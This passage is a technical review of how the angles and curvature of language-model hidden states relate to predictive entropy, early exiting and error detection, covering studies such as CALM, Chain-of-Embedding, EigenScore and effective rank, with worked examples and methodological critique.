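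For each token, they averaged the three most recent angles, which cover the current token and the four before it. Longer windows did not predict entropy any better. They left out the first six positions of every text so that the first token's extreme vector couldn't affect the results. They then fitted a straight line on nine tenths of the data, used it to predict entropy from curvature on the remaining tenth, and correlated the predictions with the actual values. They repeated this until each tenth had served as the test set.

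In both models, higher curvature went with higher entropy, most clearly in the middle layers, where the paths are straightest. The correlation peaked at about 0.15, so curvature accounts for about 2% of the variance in entropy between tokens, and the curvature at a single token is nearly useless for identifying uncertain predictions. If entropy has a standard deviation of 2 bits, guessing the average for every token gives a typical error of 2 bits, and taking curvature into account reduces it only to 1.98 bits. If both quantities are normally distributed, the token with higher curvature would also have higher entropy in about 55% of pairs.

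A weak correlation can still tell us about how a model works, provided it doesn't come from something simpler. King and colleagues tried two other measures over the same recent tokens, the average length of the hidden states and the average length of the steps. Both were more weakly related to entropy, or became related to it only in later layers. Token frequency is a more serious alternative explanation, because common and rare tokens tend to have different kinds of continuation. To control for it, they estimated each token's overall probability from 1,000 short texts that the model generated, then compared a regression on this probability alone with one that also included curvature. They plot the resulting change in correlation for each layer but don't state its size in the text. The control also leaves out other properties that could affect both curvature and entropy, such as punctuation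 or whether the token ends a word.

The relationship between curvature and entropy develops during training. King and colleagues analysed six checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B, from the untrained model to 70% of the way through its 300 billion training tokens. At first, curvature was high in all layers and hardly predicted entropy. At 0.7% of training, curvature had fallen in the early and middle layers, and its correlation with entropy had risen sharply. The timing suggests that the two changes are linked, but much else changes at this stage. An untrained model also gives almost the same flat distribution at every position, so there is little meaningful variation in entropy to predict.

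### Bending the path on purpose

To test whether curvature affects entropy, King and colleagues added a small vector to the hidden state at one token in a middle layer (layer 21 in GPT-2 XL and layer 11 in Pythia), then ran the remaining layers with everything else unchanged. The added vector was a fifth as long as the step to the next token. They repeated this 300 times per token, computed the correlation between the change in curvature and the change in entropy for each token, and averaged the correlations over tokens. They compared five sets of directions for the added vector.

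| Set | Directions allowed | Did entropy follow curvature? |
|---|---|---|
| Full space | all | not reliably |
| Random subspace | two chosen at random | not reliably |
| Activation subspace | the two along which the layer's hidden states vary most | not reliably |
| Trajectory subspace | the two main directions of the text's own steps | yes |
| Planar subspace | the plane of the two most recent steps | yes, most strongly |

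King and colleagues conclude that entropy depends selectively on curvature along the model's own path. However, part of the contrast between their tests follows from the number of dimensions in each. For small shifts, the change in entropy is roughly a weighted sum of the shift's coordinates, while the turning angle responds almost entirely to one direction in the plane of the last two steps. Suppose entropy is equally sensitive to all 1,600 directions in GPT-2 XL. For shifts within the plane, the bending direction is one of two that contribute equally to the change in entropy, so the correlation between the changes in turning angle and entropy is 1/√2, or 0.71. For shifts in the full space, it is one of 1,600, and the correlation is 1/√1600, or 0.025. King and colleagues reweighted their results so that all five sets had similar changes in curvature, but this doesn't remove the effect of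 the other 1,598 directions on entropy.

Within the plane, the correlations are positive on average, so shifts that bend the path more sharply tend to make the prediction less certain. This result is harder to dismiss, because if the two directions only had a large effect on the output, bending the path would raise the entropy for some tokens and lower it for others, and the correlations would average about zero.

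Shifting a state to straighten the path also changes what the vector contains, so the smaller turn may not be what lowers the entropy. For example, three successive states at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) form a path that turns by 90 degrees. Moving the last state to (1.2, 1) reduces the turn to 79 degrees. But the added vector (0.2, 0) is also a fifth of the difference between the first two states, so the current state now contains more of whatever distinguished the previous token from the one before it. If that information helps to predict the next token, it could lower the entropy whether or not the angle matters.

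Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by moving an earlier state, which bends the path, while keeping the current state fixed. The test would be imperfect because later layers use the earlier states through attention. Hosseini and colleagues say that such interventions can also push hidden states outside the range found in real text, and they consider avoiding this an unsolved problem.

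The effect also depends on the layer. It was weak in early layers and reversed in the late layers of Pythia, where planar shifts that bent the path lowered the entropy. King and colleagues discount the reversal because these late shifts also scrambled the order of the most probable tokens, whereas shifts in the middle layers mostly preserved it. The scrambling is a good reason not to interpret the late result as a change in confidence alone. But one would also expect the effect to change sign with depth if it depends on what the directions encode at each layer.

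### Training models to have straighter or more crooked paths

King and colleagues also trained 12-layer models with the GPT-2 Small architecture from scratch on 100 million tokens of books and Wikipedia. Three models had an extra loss term that penalised the average curvature in layers 7 and 8, three had the same term with its sign reversed, which rewarded curvature, and three had the ordinary loss.

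The paths in the middle layers became straighter or more crooked as intended, and the validation loss stayed about the same. The models with straighter paths had slightly lower entropy than ordinary models on all three evaluation datasets, and those with more crooked paths had higher entropy on two of the three. King and colleagues measured these differences only on sentences whose curvature had moved in the intended direction in both kinds of model, so the average effect over all text may be even smaller.

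They suggest that the effects are small because the models and the training data were small. The weight of the extra term never exceeded 0.01, which may be another reason. With angles in radians, straightening a layer's path by 10 degrees lowers the loss by less than 0.002.

Lowering a model's entropy without changing its loss can make its calibration better or worse. If a model's probabilities are right on average, its average entropy equals its average surprisal, which is the loss. Suppose an ordinary model has 3.5 for both, and training with the penalty lowers the entropy to 3.4 while the loss stays at 3.5. The new model is overconfident, because its probabilities imply less surprisal than the text produces. If the ordinary model had started with an entropy of 3.6, the same reduction would have corrected its underconfidence. King and colleagues leave open whether the penalty improves calibration.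 When Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from a GPT-2 model, its entropy fell and its loss hardly changed, but its calibration got worse.

King and colleagues explain that entropy can change without affecting the loss because the loss mainly constrains the probability of the token that actually comes next. The model can spread the remaining probability over many tokens or concentrate it on a few. This is true of a single prediction, but over many similar contexts each of the other plausible tokens sometimes comes next, so the loss does depend on how the model divides the probability among them.

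A stronger penalty can change the path far more. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *Semantic Tube Prediction*, propose that the hidden states of an error-free text follow a nearly straight line over short distances, and that deviations from it are noise. During fine-tuning, they pick three random positions s < r < t in a text and add a small multiple of this term to the loss:

1 − cos(h_r − h_s, h_t − h_r)

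The positions needn't be adjacent, so the term straightens the path over longer stretches as well as from token to token. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to turn English descriptions into regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. With ordinary fine-tuning, the term was about 1.4, which means an average cosine of −0.4 and a typical turn of about 114 degrees. This is closer to the 1.5 expected from unrelated points than to the 1.0 expected from the independent steps of Brownian motion, which they compare it to. With the strongest penalty they plot, the term fell to 0.6, which means an average cosine of 0.4 and a typical turn of about 66 degrees, and the next-token loss stayed the same.

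The path can therefore become much straighter without any gain in average surprisal. One possible reason is that a model can satisfy the penalty without changing its predictions much. For example, one coordinate could grow steadily from token to token, so that all the steps point partly in the same direction. This would hardly change the predictions if the unembedding matrix made little use of that coordinate.

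The penalty improved answer accuracy. With a sixteenth of the training examples, the model matched ordinary fine-tuning on the full set, but it went through those examples 16 times as often, so it needed no less computation. This result comes from a single dataset. Accuracy was highest at a quarter of the strongest penalty, so the straightest paths didn't give the best answers. Huang and colleagues also tried penalising the angle between adjacent steps, which King and colleagues studied, but this worked less well than using random positions. They didn't measure entropy or calibration in these experiments. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) reports that in conversations, hidden states reverse direction less often between turns when the model solves the task, but this finding concerns whole turns and correctness, not certainty about the next token.

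## How a token's direction settles from layer to layer

Curvature measures how the path of hidden states bends from one token to the next at a fixed layer. We can also follow a single token's vector through the layers. If its direction stops changing well before the last layer, the model may have finished its prediction early, and several methods treat this early settling as a sign of confidence.

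### Small updates to a long vector

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a token's vectors at neighbouring layers are similar unless the update is large compared with the vector. Suppose the vector has length 10 and a layer adds an update of length 2 at a right angle to it. The tangent of the turning angle is 2/10, so the vector turns by about 11 degrees, and the cosine between the old and new vectors is 0.98. The same update would turn a vector of length 50 by only 2.3 degrees.

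Small turns add up over many layers. The table shows how a vector changes over 25 updates of length 2, each perpendicular to the starting vector and to all the other updates.

| Updates so far | Length of the vector | Turn caused by the next update | Cosine with the final vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 11.3° | 0.71 |
| 12 | 12.2 | 9.3° | 0.86 |
| 24 | 14.0 | 8.1° | 0.99 |

These updates are unrelated, yet at each layer the vector turns less and its cosine with the final vector rises. The same two patterns in a real model are therefore weak evidence that the model is settling on an answer.

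### Similar layers and similar predictions

In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) compared the simple cosine between one input's vectors at two layers with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a more complex and widely used measure of similarity between layers. For each layer, CKA makes a table of the dot products between the vectors of every pair of inputs, then computes the cosine between two layers' tables. Rotating all of a layer's vectors together leaves its table, and therefore CKA, unchanged, but can change the simple cosine.

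Jiang and colleagues trained DeiT-S, an image transformer with 384 dimensions, on two image collections and subtracted each layer's mean vector before computing cosines. The cosine and CKA followed the same trend across layers, which suggests that the layers rotate the vectors very little. The researchers attribute this to the residual connections. When they left these connections out of a nine-layer network without attention, trained on handwritten digits, CKA no longer followed the same trend as the cosine.

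The closer two layers were, the higher the cosine between their vectors, and vectors from distant layers were almost at right angles. To explain this, Jiang and colleagues assume that a fully trained transformer moves each vector in a straight line from its first state to its last. Moving straight towards the last state always shrinks the angle to it, so the cosine with the last layer must rise at every step. The researchers acknowledge that the path in real networks may be only approximately straight. The unrelated updates in the table above produce the same rise without a straight path, so the rise doesn't confirm the assumption.

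A second theorem covers predictions made by applying the last layer's classifier to the vectors of earlier layers. It states that if the cosine with the final vector rises from one layer to the next, so does the probability of the correct class. The theorem assumes complete neural collapse, including the alignment of class means with output vectors. In the ICLR 2025 version of *Tracing Representation Progression*, the proofs also assume that the vectors at the two layers have the same length and that the change between them favours no incorrect class over the others.

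These conditions matter in a language model. Suppose two tokens have the unembedding vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a hidden state of length 10 changes from (1, 0, 9.95) to (2, 4, 8.94). Its cosine with the first token's vector rises from 0.1 to 0.2, but that token's probability falls from 0.73 to 0.12 because the second token's logit rises more. Wu and Papyan also found no such alignment in small language models. Because neural collapse puts every input at the mean of its correct class, the theorem doesn't cover wrong predictions.

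Jiang and colleagues then trained models to predict well from every layer, by applying the final classifier to each layer's output and averaging the losses. This raised the cosines between layers and made the early layers more accurate, both in DeiT-S and in a fine-tuned GPT-2. In DeiT-S, they also tried adding the cosine itself to the loss. Accuracy hardly improved, but because the cosines hardly rose either, this is a poor test of whether higher cosines cause better early predictions.

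### When the top prediction stops changing

The logit lens applies the final normalisation and unembedding matrix to a middle layer's hidden state, which gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers. In 2022, Geva and colleagues used "saturation event" for the point after which the top token stays the same up to the last layer. Jiang and colleagues found such events in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but they show only a few examples.

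*Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (Brothers, Tien and colleagues, 2024) follows the top token through the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL as the model completes English idioms. The table shows five of the paper's ten most extreme cases, three with high final confidence and two with low.

| Prompt | Some earlier top tokens | Final top token | Top token from layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| wet behind the | same, dry, veil | ears | 20 |
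| every cloud has a silver | coin, medal, fish | lining | 23 |
| pie in the | pudding, mouth, pie | sky | 38 |
| never | quite, theless, forget | mind | 48 |
| on the | same, occasion, verge | nose | 48 |

After "never", the top token was "theless" (as in "nevertheless") from layer 8 through layer 42. It then changed to "forget", to a comma, and finally to "mind", the correct answer. A token can stay on top for 35 layers and still be replaced, so we can identify saturation with certainty only after running the whole model.

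The hidden state's direction can keep changing after the top token has settled. An entropy neuron, for example, can turn the hidden state considerably without changing the ranking of the tokens. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) compared the final hidden state in T5 models with the state at the earliest layer that already gave the same token. The cosine between the two was much lower for longer outputs and in models with larger decoders, the part of T5 that writes the output.

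When two tokens are nearly tied for the top prediction, a tiny change in the hidden state's direction can switch which one ranks first, so even hidden states with a cosine near 1 can give different predictions.

### Convergence towards the predicted token

Brothers and colleagues asked GPT-2 XL to supply the last word of 330 idioms. At every layer, they computed the cosine between the residual-stream vector at the last position and the embedding of the token the model finally chose, and found that this cosine rose with depth. GPT-2 uses the same vectors for input and output, so the chosen token's embedding is also its unembedding vector.

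Some of this rise is built into the test, because the chosen token is by definition the one with the highest logit at the final layer. Brothers and colleagues avoided this problem by repeating the measurement with the idiom's true last word, but they report no score for how well the cosines separate right answers from wrong ones. Nielsen's shift of the unembedding vectors could also change either set of cosines without changing any prediction.

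Their detection score comes from cross-entropy. At each layer, they used the logit lens to compute the surprisal of the token the model finally chose. At the last layer, the surprisal averaged 0.43 for right answers and 1.91 for wrong ones, corresponding to probabilities of about 0.65 and 0.15. The score had an AUROC of 92%, meaning that if one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, the right one gets the better score 92% of the time. Chance level is 50%.

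Brothers and colleagues conclude that the speed and degree of convergence reflect the model's uncertainty. Their plots show right and wrong answers separating before the last layer, but the 92% comes from the last layer, where the score depends only on the top token's probability. That figure is therefore evidence that ordinary output confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't show whether the speed of convergence would add anything.

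The idioms also differ greatly in difficulty. Many prompts are a single word, such as "green" or "a", that could continue in many ways, while "great minds think" has one obvious ending. Prompts that are too short could cause both slow convergence and wrong answers. Brothers and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't distinguish a prompt's many possible endings from the model's uncertainty, and that it wouldn't detect a confident mistake.

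### Stopping early when the direction settles

Skipping later layers that hardly change a vector saves computation. Early-exit methods generate a token from a middle layer once a confidence score passes a threshold. One such score is the cosine similarity between the hidden states of neighbouring layers. *An Efficient Inference Framework for Early-exit Large Language Models* (2024) describes the assumption behind this score, which is that if two neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, the states at the remaining layers will be similar too.

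Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, tested this score in a method they call CALM. They used a T5 model with eight decoder layers, trained so that every layer could make predictions, and compared three scores:

- the cosine between the hidden states of the current and previous layers
- the gap between the two highest token probabilities at the current layer
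- the output of a small linear classifier, trained to recognise when the current layer's top token matches the final layer's

For each score, they chose a threshold that kept the output close to the full model's output on average. The tolerance below is the largest average difference allowed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average number of decoder layers used per token.

| Tolerance and score | News summaries | English–French translation | Question answering |
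|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, probability gap | 5.73 | 3.35 | 1.65 |
| 0.1, classifier | 7.16 | 5.50 | 2.59 |
| 0.1, cosine | 8.00 | 7.68 | 2.00 |
| 0.25, probability gap | 2.62 | 1.76 | 1.03 |
| 0.25, classifier | 4.51 | 2.97 | 1.37 |
| 0.25, cosine | 7.97 | 2.84 | 2.00 |

The probability gap used the fewest layers in every case. The cosine can't stop a token before the second layer, so its average of 2.00 in question answering means that almost every token stopped as soon as it could. In the summaries, almost no token stopped early. In most of the table, then, the cosine stopped nearly all tokens at about the same point, whether they were easy or hard. Schuster and colleagues also report that it often did worse than using a fixed number of layers for every token.

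One possible reason is that residual updates keep the cosines within a narrow range. A turn of less than 18 degrees gives a cosine between 0.95 and 1, and Schuster and colleagues tried thresholds in steps of 0.05. If most turns are smaller than that, a threshold of 0.95 stops nearly every token and a threshold of 1 stops none. A finer scale might have helped if the small differences between cosines carried information.

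The cosine takes less computation than the probability gap, which requires probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every layer. In translation at the looser tolerance, the probability gap increased the decoder's total number of operations, while the cosine roughly halved it. The probability gap still gave the larger speedup, 2.83 times against 1.55 for the cosine, because the next layer can start while the probabilities are being computed. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning in Early-Exit LLMs* (2024) keeps probability-based scores but reduces the computation by considering fewer tokens.

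Schuster and colleagues also estimated what a perfect confidence score could achieve by stopping at the first layer whose top token matched the final layer's. This took only about 1.5 layers per token in the summaries and barely lowered their quality. Later tokens need the hidden states of earlier tokens even at layers those tokens skipped, so CALM copies the last computed state into the skipped layers. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* found that this copying does more harm in larger models. On a dialogue-summary task, perfect stopping lowered the quality score by 0.67 points in T5-small and by 1.24 in T5-large. The lower cosines between early and final states may explain this, since a copy is a worse substitute when the true vector would have kept changing direction.

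Later work gives little reason to expect cosine similarity to work better in current models. *Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models* (2024), whose experiments included Llama 2 13B Chat, found no significant trend in the similarity of hidden states across layers, even after training for early exits. The best exit layer was also earlier for nouns, symbols and adjectives than for punctuation and words such as "the", so early settling may partly reflect the type of token.

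*A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025) describes methods that stop only after the similarity has passed the threshold at several layers. This prevents a model from stopping too soon because of a single layer where the direction barely changes, but not because of a long plateau like the one after "never". *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) reports that recent models are less suited to early exiting in general than older ones such as Llama 2 7B. Further training tended to make a model less suited to it, and the type of task made little difference.

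All these experiments test whether more layers would change the output. A good score for early exiting therefore predicts agreement with the full model, which may itself be wrong.

### Scoring a whole answer by its path

Chain-of-Embedding aims to predict correctness from the hidden states without any labelled examples. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, average the hidden states of all the tokens in an answer at each layer. This gives one vector h(l) per layer, and the vectors form a path from the input embeddings to the last layer. They measure the length and the angle of each change:

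M(l) = |h(l+1) − h(l)|

A(l) = the angle between h(l) and h(l+1)

Their first score, CoE-R, compares these with the distance M_total and the angle A_total between the two ends of the path:

CoE-R = average over layers of (M(l) / M_total − A(l) / A_total)

A higher CoE-R score predicts a right answer. The score rises when a path takes detours that add distance without adding much turning. For example, a path from (1, 0) to (0, 1) might have one layer in between. If the middle state is (0.5, 0.5), the path is straight, and each step covers half the straight-line distance between the endpoints and half the angle between them, so the score is 0. If the middle state is (1, 1), each step still covers half the angle but 0.71 of that distance, so the score is 0.21.

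In Wang and colleagues' plots for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the average paths pass far from both their start and their end, so the straight-line assumption that Jiang and colleagues used poorly describes averaged answers in this model. Under that assumption, every answer would score 0, because all straight paths do.

In the same model, right answers had longer steps and smaller angles than wrong ones, relative to the ends of the path. The difference in angle may come largely from the lengths of the hidden states. In Wang and colleagues' plots, the middle states of wrong answers lay closer to the origin, and the same step turns a short vector more than a long one. This geometric explanation is more direct than their comparison to slow, deliberate thinking in humans.

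The second score, CoE-C, treats each layer's change as an arrow of length M(l) pointing in the direction A(l) in a plane, averages the arrows and takes the length of the result:

CoE-C = | average over layers of M(l) × (cos A(l), sin A(l)) |

If every layer turns the vector by the same angle, all the arrows point the same way and CoE-C equals the average step length, whether that angle is 5 degrees or 50. Only differences between the layers' angles lower the score, and moderate differences have little effect. If the angles alternate between 10 and 30 degrees and all steps have the same length, the score is 1.5% below the average step length.

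Wang and colleagues tested the parts of their scores separately. The table gives the AUROC for two instruction-tuned models.

| Model and type of question | Step length alone | Angle alone | CoE-R | CoE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 74.5% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning | 55.6% | 62.7% | 63.1% | 55.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, knowledge | 61.8% | 63.9% | 64.2% | 62.5% |
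| Llama 3 8B, reading comprehension | 56.9% | 64.3% | 64.8% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2 7B, mathematics | 75.7% | 68.1% | 75.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2 7B, reasoning | 62.0% | 64.5% | 66.7% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2 7B, knowledge | 61.1% | 61.9% | 63.1% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2 7B, reading comprehension | 71.0% | 69.5% | 71.9% | 70.9% |

The angle alone separated right from wrong answers better than chance in all eight cases. CoE-C stayed within 1.6 points of step length alone, as the formula suggests. An AUROC between 60% and 77% means that the features of right and wrong answers in Qwen2 overlap a great deal, although Wang and colleagues describe them as not overlapping.

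Across seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, CoE-C had an average AUROC of 75% in mathematics and 64% to 65% on the other types of question, better than output entropy. CoE-R did about as well in most cases but failed in Qwen1.5-7B, where its AUROC in mathematics was 38%. A value below 50% means that wrong answers usually scored higher than right ones.

Answer length may confound the scores, because the component that all tokens share makes up more of the average in longer answers. If a model writes longer answers to problems it can't solve, the scores could partly measure length. Comparing right and wrong answers of equal length would test this.

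### Different paths with the same score

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, tested Chain-of-Embedding on other models and datasets. The table gives their AUROC values for two instruction-tuned Llama models.

| Dataset | CoE-R, Llama 3.2 3B | CoE-R, Llama 3.1 8B | CoE-C, Llama 3.2 3B | CoE-C, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
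| TriviaQA (trivia) | 53% | 38% | 67% | 65% |
| SciQ (science) | 65% | 32% | 75% | 70% |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 47% | 51% | 62% | 56% |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 55% | 66% | 46% | 52% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 60% | 53% | 59% | 71% |
| MMLU (mixed exam questions) | 50% | 48% | 50% | 51% |
| CommonsenseQA | 51% | 51% | 61% | 54% |

On SciQ, a high CoE-R indicated a right answer in the 3B model and a wrong one in the 8B model. An AUROC of 32% is as informative as one of 68% if we reverse the score, but we need labelled answers to know whether to reverse it. Srey and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the length and angle features, using correctness labels, and it consistently did better than the fixed formulas. The path therefore contains some information about correctness, but the pattern that goes with a right answer varies with the model and the task.

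They also show pairs of answers with identical CoE-C scores but clearly different paths. In an invented example of this problem, the hidden state has length 10 at all five layers and moves in a plane. The first column gives its direction at each layer.

| Direction at five layers | CoE-C | Circular variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0°, 30°, 60°, 90°, 120° | 5.2 | 0.25 |
| 0°, 30°, 0°, 30°, 0° | 5.2 | 0.03 |
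| 0°, 90°, 90°, 90°, 90° | 3.5 | 0.18 |
| 0°, 0°, 0°, 0°, 90° | 3.5 | 0.18 |

The first path turns steadily, while the second swings back and forth and ends where it began. CoE-C is the same for both because it uses only the sizes of the individual changes. Srey and colleagues replace it with measures of how widely the layers' vectors spread, including circular variance. They scale each layer's vector to length 1, average these vectors over the layers, and subtract the length of the average from 1:

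circular variance = 1 − |average of h(l) / |h(l)| over all layers|

Like dispersion, circular variance depends only on the average cosine over all pairs, in this case pairs of layers. Because it compares every layer with every other, it separates the first two paths in the table. It doesn't separate the last two, because the order of the layers doesn't affect the average. The third vector settles after one step and the fourth changes direction only at the last layer, so circular variance doesn't reflect the difference that matters for saturation.

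Circular variance, used without any training, detected errors better on average than either CoE score in Srey and colleagues' comparison. Their full method, SIVR, computes three numbers for each token of an answer: the circular variance, the entropy of the token's output distribution, and a measure of spread that also accounts for the vectors' lengths. A small transformer, trained on answers labelled right or wrong, uses this sequence to estimate whether the answer is wrong. Keeping the tokens separate preserves local signals, such as the sharp rise in the length-sensitive measure at the mistaken word "Portugal" in "Praia is a city in Portugal, not a country".

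SIVR's AUROC on the seven datasets ranged from 51% to 89% in the 3B model and from 64% to 89% in the 8B model. SIVR beat both Chain-of-Embedding scores on every dataset in both models, but unlike them, it learns from labels and uses output entropy. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from measuring directions differently.

### How a wrong prediction can settle

A vector stops turning when the remaining updates are small compared with its length or point the same way as the vector. Either can happen when the prediction is wrong. Suppose the unembedding vector of "Sydney" is (1, 0) and that of "Canberra" is (0, 1), and every layer adds the update (2, 0.5) to the hidden state for "The capital of Australia is". After enough layers, the hidden state settles close to the direction of (2, 0.5), which gives "Sydney" a higher score than the correct answer, "Canberra".

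| Hidden state | Direction | Turn since the previous layer |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 26.6° | |
| (4, 1.5) | 20.6° | 6.0° |
| (6, 2) | 18.4° | 2.1° |
| (8, 2.5) | 17.4° | 1.1° |

The direction settles on the wrong city because every layer's update moves it toward that city. This could happen if the training text often mentioned Sydney together with Australia, or if the prompt contained a misleading statement that attention copied forward. Later layers can correct the mistake only by adding contrary information, which they can't do if the model lacks the fact.

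If we swap the two coordinates in every state and update, the path settles on Canberra with the same angles between layers. These angles can therefore indicate correctness only if right and wrong answers tend to follow differently shaped paths in a given model. The SciQ results show that this tendency can reverse even between two Llama models.

A settled direction doesn't require a confident prediction either. If the state starts at (1, 1) and each layer adds (0.2, 0.2), the cosine between any two layers is 1, but the two cities remain equally likely.

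## Whether angles reveal errors that output probabilities miss

A model already computes a probability for every possible next token, so calculating output entropy takes almost no extra computation. An angle measure is worth computing only if it provides information that entropy doesn't. Entropy fails most seriously when the model is confident and wrong. If a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.95, its output probabilities give no sign of the error, so any sign would have to come from elsewhere, such as its hidden states.

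### How AUROC scores an error detector

Most studies evaluate error detectors by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If each right answer is paired with each wrong one, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty score. Suppose three right answers score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.5 and 0.9. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six pairs (all but 0.5 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 83%.

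AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Changing the 0.9 to 0.61 or to 1,000 leaves the AUROC at 83%, so a high AUROC doesn't show that a score is calibrated.

AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, but the usefulness of a warning does. Suppose a threshold flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong, 78% of the flagged answers are wrong. If only 100 are wrong, that share falls to 28%.

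### EigenScore

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, proposed a score called EigenScore that measures how far apart the hidden states of several answers to one question lie. A small spread counts as a sign of confidence. The method has four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Take the hidden state of each answer's last token in the middle layer.
3. Subtract from each vector the average of its own coordinates, then compute the dot product of every pair of vectors. This gives a 10 × 10 matrix.
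4. Add 0.001 to each diagonal entry and average the logarithms of the matrix's eigenvalues λ.

EigenScore = (1/10) × sum of ln(λ_i)

If there are only two answers, and their vectors have length 1 and cosine c, the eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c, each plus the 0.001.

| Cosine between two answers | EigenScore |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | −0.83 |
| 0.99 | −1.91 |
| 1 | −3.11 |

The score also depends on the lengths of the vectors. If their cosine is 0.9, doubling both lengths raises the score by 1.38, more than making the vectors perpendicular would.

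A component shared by all hidden states affects EigenScore less than it affects cosines. Suppose the hidden states for ten answers are vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other. Adding the same perpendicular vector of length 3 to each one raises the cosine between every pair from 0 to 0.9, but it raises EigenScore only from 0 to 0.45, because it enlarges just one of the ten eigenvalues. Chen and colleagues interpret the score as the entropy of a normal distribution over the answers' vectors. This interpretation is approximate, because a true covariance would subtract the average over the ten answers, while step 3 subtracts the average over coordinates.

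They tested the method on LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B with four question sets. In CoQA and SQuAD the model reads a passage first, while in Natural Questions and TriviaQA it answers from memory. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA-7B. An answer counted as correct if a separate model scored it as very similar to the reference answer.

| Score | CoQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
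| Average surprisal of one answer's tokens | 64.1% | 57.5% | 74.0% | 83.6% |
| The same, averaged over ten answers | 68.7% | 70.1% | 72.8% | 83.4% |
| Word overlap between the ten answers | 74.8% | 74.9% | 73.8% | 82.6% |
| EigenScore | 80.4% | 81.5% | 76.5% | 82.7% |

On TriviaQA, where most answers have one or two words, the surprisal of a single answer did slightly better than EigenScore. On the passage questions in CoQA and SQuAD, EigenScore did 16 to 24 points better than surprisal, but most of that gain comes from sampling several answers. Measuring word overlap among the same ten answers, without using hidden states, gives about two thirds of the gain on CoQA and nearly three quarters on SQuAD. EigenScore adds another 5.6 points on CoQA and 6.6 on SQuAD. These extra points could come from hidden states being similar when answers say the same thing in different words, but comparing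 the meanings of the texts could also detect this.

Errors were much easier to detect from the hidden states of middle layers than from those of early layers or the last layer. Using the last token also worked better than averaging over the answer's tokens, which makes long answers look alike. Accuracy improved with more samples, up to about 15. At temperatures above 1, which flatten the token probabilities, both EigenScore and word overlap became much less accurate, presumably because answers then vary even on questions the model can answer correctly.

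### Effective rank and semantic entropy

In *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of hidden states but measure their spread by effective rank, the smooth count of directions. They compute it over the vectors of ten answers and interpret it as the effective number of distinct meanings among the answers.

If five answers share one vector and the other five share a vector of equal length at a right angle to it, the effective rank is 2. If the two vectors have a cosine of 0.9, the effective rank falls to 1.62, although the answers still have two meanings. A nine-to-one split between perpendicular vectors of equal length gives 1.75. Because the method doesn't subtract the mean, a direction that all answers share can make an evenly divided model look more certain than one that nearly always gives the same answer.

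The most informative comparison is with semantic entropy, which does not use angles. It uses a separate language model to group the sampled answers by meaning, then computes the entropy over the groups. One version weights each answer by its token probabilities, and a discrete version counts the answers in each group. The table gives the AUROC averaged over TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions.

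| Score | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 13B Chat | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 76.4% | 75.5% | 77.7% |
| EigenScore | 76.2% | 75.2% | 77.1% |
| Semantic entropy | 75.9% | 75.0% | 77.4% |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 75.9% | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Average surprisal over ten answers | 61.6% | 65.7% | 63.7% |

Effective rank had the highest score in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, but its average lead over the best alternative was only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Drawing 15 answers instead of 10 changed its score on BioASQ by 2.7 points, so such a small lead is weak evidence that effective rank is better.

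The table also provides an independent test of EigenScore. EigenScore beat average surprisal by 9 to 15 points, which confirms that the spread of sampled answers contains information that token probabilities miss. But discrete semantic entropy, which uses only the text of the answers, did about as well. Hidden states therefore seem to be a convenient way to compare the meanings of answers, but these averages show little sign that hidden states reveal errors that the text doesn't.

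Effective rank is convenient because it needs no second model. Sampling and scoring took 9.5 seconds per question with effective rank and 11.7 with semantic entropy. Nearly all of that time goes into generating the ten answers, which takes far more computation than reading the entropy of one answer.

Wang and colleagues also tried using a single answer instead of sampling several. For each answer from Llama 2 7B Chat, they computed the effective rank over every three consecutive layers and averaged the results. The average was about 1.9 for nearly every answer and gave an AUROC of only about 57%.

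### Many valid answers or missing knowledge

A wide spread can mean that a question has many right answers (aleatoric uncertainty) or that the model doesn't know the right one (epistemic uncertainty). In this invented example, a model answers three questions ten times each.

| Question | Sampled answers | Spread | Wrong answers |
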